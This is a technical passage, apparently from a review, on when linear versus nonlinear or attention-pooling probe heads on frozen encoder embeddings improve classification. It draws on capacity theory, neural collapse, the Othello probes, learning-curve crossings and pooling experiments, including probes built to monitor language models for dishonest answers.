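With a 768-dimensional embedding and a bias, $d$ is 769. For up to 769 points, the sum equals the number of possible labellings, so a linear head can fit any of them. Beyond that, the share of labellings it can fit stays near 100% for a while and then drops sharply. The table's values for 769 and 1,538 points are exact, and the rest use the normal approximation to the binomial.

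| Labelled examples | Share of two-class labellings that a linear head can fit perfectly |
|---|---|
| 769 | 100% |
| 1,400 | 99.99% |
| 1,500 | 84% |
| 1,538 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 6% |
| 1,700 | 0.004% |

The halfway point is always at $2d$, or two examples per weight. Cover (1964) had reported this capacity in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*.

With 1,000 labelled examples, a linear head with a weak enough penalty would almost certainly fit every label even if the labels were assigned by coin flip, but it would score about 50% on new examples. A perfect fit to the training data is therefore no evidence that the classes are linearly accessible, and only accuracy on examples outside the training set can show that. Reed and Marks mention a rule of thumb from linear regression of three or more training examples per dimension, which would be at least about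 2,300 here.

Embeddings may not be in general position, in which case the capacity can be much lower. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends the theorem to data that occupy only a small part of the space. It breaks the data into components and shows that the capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any component spans. If the embeddings lay exactly in a 50-dimensional subspace, the bias would bring the number of dimensions to 51 and the capacity to 102, even if each vector had 768 entries. Small variations in other directions would restore the full capacity, but a head could use them only with large weights, which the L2 penalty discourages.

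Cover's theorem also treats all labellings as equally likely, but real labels aren't random. Reed and Marks note that two well-separated clusters are linearly separable however many points they contain. Whether a linear head works on a large dataset depends on whether the encoder produces such clusters.

### What softmax training does to the last layer

The final layer of a network trained to classify images is a logistic regression on the vector that the encoder outputs. Training adjusts the encoder and this final layer together, and the loss can approach zero only if weighted sums of the vector's features separate the classes. The encoder therefore has to perform any nonlinear transformation needed to make the classes linearly separable.

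Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after the network has stopped making errors on its training set. They found four changes, which together they named neural collapse:

1. The last-layer vectors of each class shrink towards their class mean.
2. The class means, measured from their overall centre, become equally long and equally far apart in angle.
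3. The weights of the final layer line up with the class means.
4. The network's prediction becomes the class with the nearest mean.

With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two centred class means approaches $-1/(C-1)$. For ten classes that is $-1/9$, or an angle of about 96 degrees. If the centred means are the weights of a linear head, an example at its own class mean $\mu$ scores $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ for the right class and $-\lVert\mu\rVert^2/9$ for each of the others, so a hidden layer would not improve its classification.

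Later theoretical work supports parts of this. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) cites one proof that wide networks trained with weight decay exhibit neural collapse, and another that collapse is globally optimal in deep regularised residual networks and transformers.

These results concern training examples, but the head has to work on new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) finds that collapse occurs on training data but not on test data, for instance with ResNet18, a small image network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The test vectors stay spread around the class means. A flat boundary may still separate them easily, but neural collapse doesn't guarantee it.

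Collapse is also specific to the labels used in pretraining. If spaniels and terriers both carry the label "dog", complete collapse would put them all at the same point, so neither logistic regression nor an MLP could tell the breeds apart. Real networks don't collapse completely, so they keep some detail within each class. But the *Limitations* paper describes experiments in which longer training made the last-layer features worse for a different task.

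This fits Chen and colleagues' particle-decay results, in which an MLP head beat logistic regression by more when pretraining didn't use the decay-channel labels.

### Guarantees for contrastive pretraining

Many encoders are trained without class labels. In contrastive pretraining, the encoder learns to give similar vectors to two related inputs, usually two distorted crops of one photograph, and dissimilar vectors to unrelated inputs. Training measures similarity by the dot product, which is a weighted sum of one vector's entries when the other vector is held fixed. This kind of training therefore also favours features that suit a linear head.

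Saunshi and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, turned this into a guarantee. They assume that every input belongs to a hidden class. Pretraining draws an input $x$ and a partner $x^+$ independently from one hidden class, and a contrasting input $x^-$ from a class picked at random. With $f$ as the encoder, the loss is the average of

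$$\ell\bigl(f(x)\cdot f(x^+) - f(x)\cdot f(x^-)\bigr), \qquad \ell(v) = \log_2(1 + e^{-v}).$$

Now replace $f(x^+)$ and $f(x^-)$ with the mean vectors of their classes, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$. Because $\ell$ is convex, averaging inside it can only lower the loss. What remains is $\ell\bigl(f(x)\cdot(\mu_+ - \mu_-)\bigr)$, the loss of a linear head whose weights are the difference between two class means. Sometimes the contrasting input happens to come from the same hidden class as $x$. The difference between the means is then zero and the loss is 1. If this has probability $\tau$, then

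$$L_{\text{linear}} \le \frac{L_{\text{contrastive}} - \tau}{1 - \tau}.$$

Here $L_{\text{linear}}$ is the average loss of that linear head on two-class tasks made from pairs of different hidden classes. With ten equally common classes, $\tau$ is 0.1, so a contrastive loss of 0.28 would guarantee that $L_{\text{linear}}$ is at most 0.2.

The independence assumption is the weak point. Two crops of the same photograph of a dog share its background, lighting and pose, which makes them much more alike than two independent pictures of dogs. An encoder could match crops perfectly by giving every photograph its own direction, without grouping the dogs together.

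HaoChen and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, dropped that assumption. They picture every possible crop as a point in a network and link two crops if they could come from the same photograph. Crops of different dogs may then be connected through a chain of similar-looking crops. For an encoder that minimises a particular contrastive loss, and ignoring logarithmic factors, they bound the error of a linear head by a multiple of

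$$\frac{\alpha}{\rho^2}.$$

The quantity $\alpha$ measures how often a single crop fails to reveal the label, and $\rho$ is large if the network of crops can't be cut into many pieces without breaking many links. The number of pieces is about half the embedding's dimension, so a wider embedding gives a better guarantee.

The guarantee is useless for labels with a large $\alpha$. If pretraining randomly changes the colours of photographs, an altered view may no longer show whether a flower was red or blue, so $\alpha$ is large for flower colour. With the same encoder, $\alpha$ can be small for species. A linear head may still work well when $\alpha$ is large, because the result gives only an upper limit on the error. The result also doesn't show that an MLP would do better.

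### Linear readout inside language models

Researchers often apply linear heads to vectors that no softmax or contrastive loss acts on directly, such as those in a language model's middle layers. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, offer one explanation for why this works. They propose that a network stores a sentence as pairs of a role and a filler, such as "subject" and "actor", and adds the pairs together:

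$$h = \sum_i f_i\, r_i^{\top}.$$

Here $f_i$ is the vector for a filler and $r_i$ is the vector for its role. If the role vectors are linearly independent, there is a vector $u_j$ such that $r_j \cdot u_j = 1$ and $r_i \cdot u_j = 0$ for every other role $i$. Multiplying $h$ by $u_j$ then returns $f_j$, the filler of role $j$. A linear head can do this because the multiplication is linear in $h$.

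Zhang and McCoy tested the idea on small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six symbols. When they replaced the network's internal vector with an approximation built from such pairs, the network still produced the right output 99.97% of the time. They also built linear classifiers directly from the approximation, and these did about as well as classifiers trained in the usual way. The approximation fit large language models less closely, capturing at least 60% of the variation in their vectors, compared with over 90% for models designed to embed text. All the sentences in these tests followed a single subject–verb–object template.

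Even if this account is right, it covers only questions about one role at a time. A linear head could identify the first symbol of a sequence or the last, but whether they match depends on both together. With only two possible symbols, checking for a match is the exclusive-or problem again, with the answers swapped.

### Other layers, objectives and labels

How linearly accessible a label is can depend on the encoder layer. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) fitted a linear classifier and an MLP to each layer of many language models, to predict a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense. The linear classifier predicted inflection well at every layer. It also predicted the base form well in early layers, but the MLP had a growing advantage in later ones. A likely reason is that later layers help predict the next word, which doesn't require the current word's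 base form to remain linearly accessible.

Whether a linear boundary is enough also depends on the pretraining objective. An encoder trained to reconstruct missing pixels passes its vectors to a decoder that may be highly nonlinear, so its training doesn't require classes to be linearly separable. Contrastive or image–text training produces vectors better suited to a linear head, but Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) observe in *How to Probe* that these encoders aren't necessarily optimised to separate the classes of an arbitrary new task either. They found that MLP heads consistently improved classification accuracy on frozen image encoders. One of their datasets, ImageNet, has over a million labelled photographs, so their MLPs had far more labels to learn from than those in the small episodes of Zhang, Zhong and colleagues.

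A linear head can also fail when the label doesn't match how the encoder arranges its inputs. If an encoder places the seven days of the week around a circle, a straight line can separate any one day from the other six, so a linear head can identify the day even though the days don't lie in order along any single direction. But no straight line can separate Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday from the other three days, because the two classes alternate around the circle. By Cover's formula, a line can produce only 44 of the 128 ways to split the seven days into two classes. An MLP head could learn the alternating split from enough examples, and so could a linear head if the encoder stored each day in its own dimension.

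### The Othello probes

The best-known reversal of a nonlinear result comes from a network that plays Othello. In this game, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and a move flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict a legal next move from lists of moves, without ever showing it a board or the rules.

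Li and colleagues then tested whether the network's internal vectors held the state of the board. For each square, they trained a classifier to predict whether it was black, white or empty. Linear classifiers got at least 20% of the squares wrong at every layer. An MLP with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%. On a network with random weights, the MLP's error was about 26%, so it couldn't have worked out the board by itself from arbitrary features. Li and colleagues concluded that the network had learned a nonlinear representation of the board.

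*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) studied the same network but labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. With these labels, linear classifiers got about 99% of the squares right in the later layers. Adding a classifier's direction to the network's internal vectors could also change its predicted moves, which suggests that the network was using this information. *AdaptiveK* (2025) lists game states alongside sentiment and truthfulness as examples of linearly encoded features.

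The two results are compatible because colour is an exclusive-or of the new label and the turn. Write $m = +1$ for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and $m = -1$ for one that belongs to the opponent. Write $t = +1$ if black is about to move and $t = -1$ if white is. Then

$$\text{colour} = m \times t,$$

with $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white. A linear head that has both $m$ and $t$ still can't compute their product. It can find the empty squares, since emptiness doesn't depend on whose turn it is, but it is stuck on colour. Train it only on positions where black is about to move and the problem disappears, because $t$ is then always $+1$ and colour equals $m$. The same head would get the colours backwards when white was about to move.

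"Mine" and "yours" are also more natural labels for a network that predicts legal moves than "black" and "white", which are the obvious labels for people watching the game. The rules are the same for both players, so a network that uses "mine" and "yours" needs to learn them only once.

### What a gap between the heads can mean

A large gap between linear and nonlinear probes is weaker evidence of a nonlinear representation than is commonly assumed. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) trained both kinds of probe to find the positions of objects in a language model's vectors, assuming that a large gap would indicate a nonlinear representation. But in the first Othello study, the gap was almost 19 points even though the same vectors encoded the board linearly under another label. A gap directly shows only that the label as defined is hard to read linearly from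 these features. Before using a larger head, it may be worth checking whether another variable, such as whose turn it is, reverses the meaning of the label. An easy test is to split the data by that variable and fit a linear head to each part.

Some properties seem to need more than a linear head. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives the example of grammatical structure, for which established probes use squared distances between word vectors. Because an unrestricted MLP may succeed through its own flexibility, the paper examines which limited families of nonlinear probes researchers can justify. A head that allows products of two features is only slightly more complex than logistic regression, and it would be enough for exclusive-or and the colours in Othello.

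An MLP can also beat a linear head and still perform poorly. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) tests whether CLIP, OpenAI's network for matching images with captions, preserves spatial relations between objects in its vector for a whole caption. At layer 2 of the text encoder, the probing score for spatial relations was 0.045 with logistic regression and 0.214 with an MLP. At layer 8, it was 0.070 with logistic regression and 0.111 with the MLP. A linear probe given only the caption's word counts scored 0.359, higher than either head at any layer.

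The MLP helped in the early layers, but a simple description of the input still worked better than the embedding. The paper concludes, partly from separate tests on the word that expresses the relation, that the caption vector has lost the relation rather than encoding it nonlinearly. The comparison of heads used one random seed and one MLP design, with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, so a different head might recover somewhat more.

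## What tells in advance whether a stronger head will help?

The number of labels is the best-supported guide, because a more flexible head usually needs more of them before it outperforms logistic regression. The linear head's remaining errors and the fit between the encoder's pretraining and the task are also useful guides, but none of these replaces testing both heads directly. One formal predictor did slightly worse on new datasets than always predicting no gain.

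### The trade between flexibility and labels

A head's error on new inputs has two parts. The first is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited labels because the head can't represent the right boundary or the embedding doesn't separate the classes. The second is estimation error, which comes from fitting weights to a limited sample and shrinks as labels are added. An MLP can have a lower floor than a linear head, but its estimation error is usually larger because it has more weights to fit.

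Here is a stylised example with invented numbers. With $n$ labels, the two heads have errors of

$$e_{\text{linear}} = 12\% + \frac{10}{n}, \qquad e_{\text{neural}} = 10\% + \frac{60}{n},$$

where $10/n$ is a fraction, so it equals 1% at $n = 1{,}000$.

| Labels | Linear head | Neural head |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 14.0% | 22.0% |
| 1,000 | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| 2,500 | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| 10,000 | 12.1% | 10.6% |
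| 100,000 | 12.0% | 10.1% |

The curves cross where $50/n$ equals two percentage points, at 2,500 labels. If the neural head's floor were 11.8% instead of 10%, they would cross at 25,000 labels, and with equal floors they would never cross. If better regularization cut the 60 to 30, they would cross at 1,000 labels. On an easy task, the floors can't be far apart. If the linear floor is 1%, a neural head can remove at most one point, and with the original estimation terms it needs at least 5,000 labels to match the linear one.

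A user can estimate the floors by training each head on half of the labels and then on all of them. If the error really has the form $a + b/n$, then

$$a = 2\,e(2n) - e(n).$$

In the example, going from 1,000 to 2,000 labels lowers the neural head's error from 16% to 13%, which gives an estimated floor of 10%. The linear head's error falls from 13% to 12.5%, which gives a floor of 12%. The neural head is still behind at 2,000 labels, but its lower floor suggests that it will eventually lead. With real data the estimate is imprecise, because an error of 13% measured on 1,000 test examples has a standard error of about one point, and the formula doubles one of the two measurements, which doubles its standard error too.

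### Where measured curves cross

Which general-purpose classifier does better also depends on the amount of data. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, describes a comparison on 36 datasets in which logistic regression did better on small samples and decision trees on large ones. A later study of 294 datasets also found that nonlinear methods did better when there was a lot of data. On frozen embeddings, in the ten-class episodes of Zhang and colleagues' TabPFN study, an untuned MLP overtook logistic regression somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 labels in total.

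Results on language-model activations are similar. Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026), in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, trained logistic regression and a small MLP on the activations of six frozen language models. One task, with 565 labelled answers, was to identify which of 23 misconceptions led to a wrong answer to a maths question. Each model was tested with two prompt formats, and the MLP beat logistic regression in only one of the 12 comparisons.

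The other task was to identify which of 25 concepts was the main one a maths problem required. It had 15,384 labelled examples, and the MLP scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.022 in macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over classes). However, each of the 3,846 problems appeared four times with the same label, so the effective sample was smaller. The tasks also differed in ways other than size, so the number of labelled examples may not fully explain the reversal.

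In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured a crossing much more closely. They trained heads on 20 language models to detect properties such as whether a factual statement is true, using between 32 and a million labels. Their small head is logistic regression on the last token's vector at one layer. The larger head, CC++, scores every token and uses all the layers. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the small head has 3,584 weights and CC++ has 100,352.

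They define error as 1 minus AUROC, so chance is 0.5. For CC++ with $D$ labels and a floor of $E_\infty$, the error roughly follows

$$E(D) = E_\infty + (0.5 - E_\infty)\,\frac{D_0}{D + D_0}.$$

$D_0$ is the number of labels that takes the head halfway from chance to its floor. When $D$ is much larger than $D_0$, the second term is close to a constant divided by $D$, as in the stylised example. In the Qwen2.5 family, $D_0$ fell from 8,200 labels for the smallest model to 240 for the largest, so no single threshold can suit every encoder.

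Wu and Wei fitted their formulas to the smaller Qwen2.5 models and predicted that the two heads' curves would cross at 9,300 labels on the 32-billion-parameter model. The measured curves crossed at 9,100. Across 200 random combinations of model and label count, choosing by the formulas gave the better head, or one within 0.005 of it, 82% of the time. The rate was 68% for switching heads at 10,000 labels regardless of the model, and 61% for always choosing CC++.

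This works only if you have already trained both heads on at least three smaller models from the same family. CC++ also reads more of the encoder's output than the small head does, so the crossing doesn't show how many labels extra flexibility alone would need.

### Naive Bayes, with fewer labels still

Logistic regression isn't always the best choice at the low end either. Naive Bayes treats the entries of the embedding as independent within each class. For entry $i$ it estimates a mean $\mu_{ci}$ in each class $c$ and, in the version that matters here, one variance $\sigma_i^2$ for all classes. The score for a class is then

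$$s_c = \sum_i \frac{\mu_{ci}}{\sigma_i^2}\, z_i + \text{constant}_c ,$$

a weighted sum, so its boundaries are as flat as those of logistic regression.

For ten classes and embeddings with 768 entries, naive Bayes estimates about 8,450 numbers, more than the 7,690 in logistic regression. But each is an average or variance that can be computed separately, while logistic regression has to fit all its weights together. The parameter count alone is therefore not enough to predict how many labels a head needs. Because naive Bayes treats the entries separately, it counts the same information twice when two entries carry it, so its error levels off at a higher value as labels are added.

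Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, argued that logistic regression reaches a lower error than naive Bayes given enough training data, but that naive Bayes may approach its own, higher limit with far fewer examples, so it is often better on small training sets. *The Shape of Learning Curves* reports that the two methods' learning curves crossed on 7 of 15 datasets.

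*Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to more than two classes and tested it on frozen image encoders. Under its assumptions, the number of labels needed to approach the limit grows in proportion to the embedding's width for logistic regression, but only with the logarithm of the width for naive Bayes. Doubling the width from 768 to 1,536 therefore doubles the labels needed for logistic regression but adds only a constant number for naive Bayes. The theory gives growth rates, not label counts. Among other things, it assumes that a fixed share of the embedding's entries differ between any two classes.

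Naive Bayes levelled off at smaller sample sizes than logistic regression for all seven encoders on both small-photograph datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It beat logistic regression at small sample sizes in about half of these settings, mostly with encoders that had learned from class labels or captions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that such encoders separate the classes more clearly. They describe tuning the penalty of logistic regression on the full training sets but not retuning it for each smaller sample, so retuning might have narrowed the gap.

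### When one class has only a handful of examples

The total number of labels can be misleading if almost all belong to one class. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied this case because a team monitoring an AI system may have thousands of examples of normal behaviour and only a few of misbehaviour. They trained heads to detect spam from the activations of one language model and dishonest answers from the activations of another.

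They compared four kinds of head. Two were logistic regressions, one on a pooled vector and the other on 1,024 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large set of mostly inactive features. The others were a cosine head, which compares each example with the average of each class, and an attention head.

With 1 to 10 positive examples, training on all the available negatives instead of only as many negatives as positives raised the five best heads' AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam (with 1,750 negatives) and 0.055 on honesty (with 340). With 50 to 150 positives, the gains fell to 0.000 and 0.007.

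Some arithmetic suggests why. Many simple heads depend on the difference between the two class means. If an entry has variance $\sigma^2$ within each class, the variance of the estimated difference is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}\right),$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positives and negatives. Five of each gives $0.4\sigma^2$. Five positives with 1,750 negatives give about $0.2\sigma^2$, which is what ten of each would give. For this purpose, then, 1,755 labels are worth about as much as 20 balanced ones, and adding more negatives can't bring the variance below $0.2\sigma^2$. Someone deciding whether there are enough labels for a stronger head should therefore start by counting the rare class.

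The attention heads had lower AUROC when negatives far outnumbered positives. With balanced training, they often had high recall while flagging only 1% of negatives. The lower AUROC is weak evidence against flexible heads in general. It may be due to how the attention heads were trained, because Tyagi and Heimersheim describe giving the rare class extra weight only for the linear and sparse-autoencoder heads.

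The benefit of extra negatives didn't clearly carry over to a new source of data. For heads trained on emails with 1 to 10 positives and tested on spam text messages, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031.

Doubling the number of positives with examples written by a language model raised AUROC by 0.026 for the five best heads, about as much as doubling the real examples would. At ten or twenty times the original number, performance fell, except for the sparse-autoencoder heads, which kept improving.

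The main experiments used fixed settings for every head, because a team with a handful of positives can't spare any for validation. Such a team also couldn't reliably choose between a linear and a neural head by testing them.

### Thirty-five datasets and five clear gains

In *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities*, Lafrance (2026) tested a stronger head on many kinds of data, comparing heads on exactly the same features. The stronger head was TabICL, an in-context tabular model like TabPFN, usually with a trained preprocessing network in front. This network is an MLP that maps the features to 256 numbers and pulls each class towards its own fixed direction. The directions are equally far apart, as in neural collapse, but training is meant to stop before each class shrinks to a single point, leaving variation that TabICL can use. The pipeline skips the preprocessing network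 for inputs with 30 features or fewer.

The baseline was the strongest lightweight classifier on the same features. This was logistic regression for embeddings, tuned over 30 settings, and usually XGBoost for hand-built features, tuned over 50.

On 30 of the 35 datasets, there was no real gain. On the other five, the pipeline gained 12.6 points on average.

| Sounds to classify | Features | Gain in points |
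|---|---|---|
| ESC-50, environmental sounds | MFCC | 18.7 |
| ESC-50 | Mel statistics | 18.0 |
| Speech Commands, short spoken words | Mel statistics | 9.6 |
| UrbanSound8K, city noises | Wav2Vec2 encoder | 9.2 |
| UrbanSound8K | MFCC | 7.3 |

MFCC and mel statistics are hand-built summaries of the frequencies in a sound, so four of the five gains involve no pretrained encoder. Eighteen of the 35 datasets use frozen encoders, and only one of those showed a gain. It used Wav2Vec2, an encoder trained on speech, to recognise noises such as those of a city street. The same recordings showed no real gain with features from AST, another audio encoder.

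The breakdown by data type shows an equally clear split between encoders and hand-built features. On the 18 encoder datasets, the pipeline and plain logistic regression, without TabICL or the preprocessing, each beat the tuned baseline or came within a point of it 13 times. On the other 17 datasets, which had hand-built features or ordinary tables, the pipeline did so 14 times and plain logistic regression only five.

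The five gains are probably too large. The pipeline has four variants, and Lafrance reports that it matched or beat the baseline on 94% of the datasets when the variant was chosen on test data, but on 77% when it was chosen on validation data, as a user would choose it. The table seems to show the variant chosen on test data, at least for Speech Commands with mel statistics, where it lists a gain of 9.6 points even though the pipeline lost when the variant was chosen on validation data. One of the four variants is plain logistic regression, so some of the ties may not involve a stronger head.

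An earlier version of the benchmark reported gains of around 41 points over an untuned linear head on three of the audio datasets. Most of this gain disappeared when tuned classifiers were included. For UrbanSound8K with MFCC features, logistic regression scored about 55%, tuned XGBoost about 90% and the pipeline about 97%, so the pipeline's lead was about 42 points over logistic regression but only about 7 over XGBoost. For ESC-50 with MFCC, the gain shrank from 41 points to 19. For ESC-50 with mel statistics, it fell from 36 points to 18. The best competing classifier there was logistic regression with tuned settings, so half of the apparent gain came from a badly fitted linear head.

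### An attempt to predict the gain

Lafrance also tried to predict which datasets would improve. The predictor is itself a logistic regression, and it takes four measurements that a user could make before trying the pipeline:

- the accuracy of the tuned baseline
- the number of principal components that hold 90% of the features' variance
- that number as a share of all the features
- a measure of how central a typical training example is among the others

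The method correctly predicted whether a stronger head would help on 32 of the 35 datasets (91.4%), predicting each one from the other 34. Always predicting "no gain" would have been right on 30 (85.7%).

On 59 new datasets, all of them ordinary tables, the predictor was right 91.5% of the time. Because gains were rare, always answering "no gain" would have scored 93.2%. The predictor correctly identified 53 of the 55 datasets with no gain but only one of the four that improved. It had been trained on only five improving datasets, so it had little chance of finding a general pattern. Lafrance recommends using it to recognise cases where the pipeline will merely match the baseline, not to find gains.

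On the original 35 datasets, the baseline's accuracy was the only one of the four measurements that made a difference when left out alone, lowering the score by 2.9 points, or one dataset. This fits the ceiling effect. But a high baseline error doesn't guarantee that a stronger head will help, since the error may also come from poor features, wrong labels or too few examples.

### A stronger head or an adapted encoder

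If logistic regression performs poorly, the first thing to check is whether it has enough labels. *The Shape of Learning Curves* recommends plotting training error next to the learning curve to detect overfitting. A linear head that is nearly perfect on its training examples but poor on new ones needs more labels or a stronger penalty, and an MLP would probably overfit more. If the errors on training and new examples are both high and close together, the linear head is near the lowest error it can reach. Then either the classes need a curved boundary or the embedding lacks the information, and these problems have different remedies.

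If several nonlinear heads score much higher than logistic regression on the same vectors, that suggests the linear decision boundary is limiting accuracy. On ESC-50 with MFCC features, accuracy rose from about 23% with logistic regression to 45% with tuned XGBoost and 64% with Lafrance's pipeline. A stronger head is worth trying in such cases, although replacing the hand-built features with a pretrained audio encoder may work better.

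If labels are plentiful and many errors remain, but nonlinear heads still don't beat logistic regression, the encoder is the more likely problem. Yapi and colleagues trained on 42,244 labelled statements and tested on accident reports from other sectors. On frozen embeddings, logistic regression reached 76.9% balanced accuracy, ahead of XGBoost (68.3%) and random forest (58.2%). Fine-tuning only the last one to three blocks of the encoder raised this to between 80.0% and 82.2%. They didn't try an MLP on the frozen embeddings, and tree methods often do badly on embeddings, so a neural head might have closed part of the gap between logistic regression and fine-tuning.

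A stronger head also may not help when simple features, such as word counts, work as well as the embedding. On reports from a private company, Yapi and colleagues got 70.1% with word frequencies, 68.9% with frozen embeddings and 81.3% with full fine-tuning. Word counts also beat CLIP's caption vectors on spatial relations. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* reports that by layer 10 the MLP no longer had any advantage over the linear head. In such cases, an earlier layer or a different input would be worth trying before a larger head.

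A mismatch between the pretraining data and the task is another reason to change the encoder. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, note that medical scans are often grey, noisy, low in contrast and three-dimensional, unlike the photographs that most image encoders learn from. They report that an image-segmentation model did poorly on the pancreas and spine without adaptation, and that fine-tuning it on expert-labelled scans significantly improved its performance on medical images. The same input mismatch arises in classification, although this evidence comes from segmentation.

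Mismatch alone doesn't show that fine-tuning will work better than a stronger head. For Wav2Vec2 on city noises, a stronger head recovered some accuracy, and Lafrance didn't report a comparison with fine-tuning that encoder. Fine-tuning also has its own estimation error, since it adjusts far more weights than any head contains, and it takes longer. On ESC-50 with AST features, fitting the pipeline took 0.24 seconds, compared with 291 seconds for the quickest of three fine-tuning runs.

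A larger encoder or more labels may be cheaper than either. In one example, Wu and Wei wanted to reduce CC++'s error on true and false statements to 0.13. Their formulas predicted that this would take 14,900 labels with a seven-billion-parameter model or 7,230 with one twice the size. They compared the two options by multiplying parameters by labels. The larger model came out slightly lower, and the measurements confirmed the choice. Its advantage would be much greater where labels are expensive and computing is cheap.

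## Why do heads that read every token often gain more?

A head that reads every token can use information that pooling removes. If a label depends on a small part of the input, averaging mixes that part with the rest, and even a very flexible classifier can't undo the mixing. Gains are largest with encoders whose pretraining didn't produce a good summary vector. With other encoders, reading every token adds little and can lower accuracy when labels are scarce.

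### A signal in one token out of 200

Suppose an input has 200 tokens and only one feature matters. In the negative class, the feature is normally distributed noise in every token, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The positive class is the same, except that the feature has a mean of 5 in one token at an unpredictable position.

Averaging the tokens shifts the feature by only $5/200 = 0.025$. The noise shrinks too, to $1/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.071$, but it is still almost three times as large as the shift. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution,

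$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.025}{0.071\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.60 .$$

Taking the maximum over the tokens works far better, with an AUROC of about 0.985, because the largest of the 200 values in a negative input is usually near 2.7, while the raised token in a positive input is usually near 5.

An MLP head on the average would do no better than a linear one, because a flat boundary is already the best way to separate two normal distributions with the same variance. Accuracy is limited here because the head receives only the average, and adding a hidden layer doesn't give it access to the individual tokens.

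The longer the input, the worse averaging does:

| Tokens | AUROC of the average | AUROC of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.760 | 0.997 |
| 200 | 0.599 | 0.985 |
| 2,500 | 0.528 | 0.948 |

The result reverses when the signal is spread over the whole input, and averaging works better than taking the maximum. If all 200 token scores rise by 0.2, the average also rises by 0.2, against the same noise of 0.071. Its AUROC is then 0.98, compared with only about 0.65 for the maximum. Averaging is therefore better suited to detecting properties such as a text's general topic, and the maximum to detecting a single incriminating phrase.

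### How attention pooling works

Attention pooling learns from the labels which tokens to weight. In the simplest version, the head has one learned vector $q$, called a query, which scores each token. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_t)}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} \exp(q \cdot h_s)}, \qquad z = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t h_t .$$

A linear head then classifies $z$. If $q$ is zero, every weight is $1/T$ and $z$ is the plain average, so averaging is a special case of attention pooling. In the 200-token example, a query that multiplies the feature by 2 gives a token with the value 5 about 94% of the total weight, compared with 0.5% under averaging.

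One query produces one weighted average, which is a limitation when the evidence lies in several places. To identify a bird, a head might need both the beak and the tail. With $M$ queries,

$$a_{j,t} = \frac{\exp(q_j \cdot h_t)}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} \exp(q_j \cdot h_s)}, \qquad y_j = W_j \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{j,t} h_t, \qquad z = [\,y_1; \dots; y_M\,].$$

Each query has its own weights over the tokens and its own matrix $W_j$, which reduces the weighted average to $d/M$ numbers. Concatenating these outputs gives a vector of the original width, so with 12 queries and a width of 768, each query contributes 64 numbers. The matrices together form what papers call the value map.

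Like an MLP head, attention pooling can give different results depending on the starting weights and the learning rate. It is also somewhat more flexible than a linear head on the average token embedding, because its attention weights depend on the input. To isolate the effect of access to individual tokens, an experiment should keep the final classifier fixed and change only the pooling.

### The same classifier with different pooling

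In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) ran this experiment on SigLIP, an encoder that Google trained to match images with captions. They drew small scenes containing a target object in one of three colours and one of two shapes, and the task was to name the combination. Between 10 and 50 other objects surrounded the target, some sharing its colour and others its shape. Every pooling method fed an MLP of the same design, with one hidden layer.

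When the target appeared alone, every method was at least 99.6% accurate, so the encoder represented the colours and shapes. The test on cluttered scenes used pairs of images made by swapping the target's colour or shape with that of another object. A head scored only if it classified both images correctly, and guessing would do that 2.8% of the time.

| Vector passed to the MLP | Pairs with both images correct |
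|---|---|
| Average of all patches | 3.5% |
| SigLIP's own summary vector | 3.2% |
| Attention pooling with one query | 93.5% |
| Average of the target's patches only | 99.3% |

The last method uses the target's true location, so it shows what the tokens contain, but a real user couldn't apply it. Attention pooling performed nearly as well without receiving the location during training.

The target was 14 pixels wide, as wide as a patch, so it covered at most four of the 729 patches. If an edit changes $m$ of $T$ tokens by an average of $\Delta$, the overall average moves by only

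$$\frac{m}{T}\,\Delta .$$

If the relevant object covers four patches, changing it moves the average by about 1/180 of the change in each of those tokens. Changes to the irrelevant objects also move the average, and they affect many patches at once.

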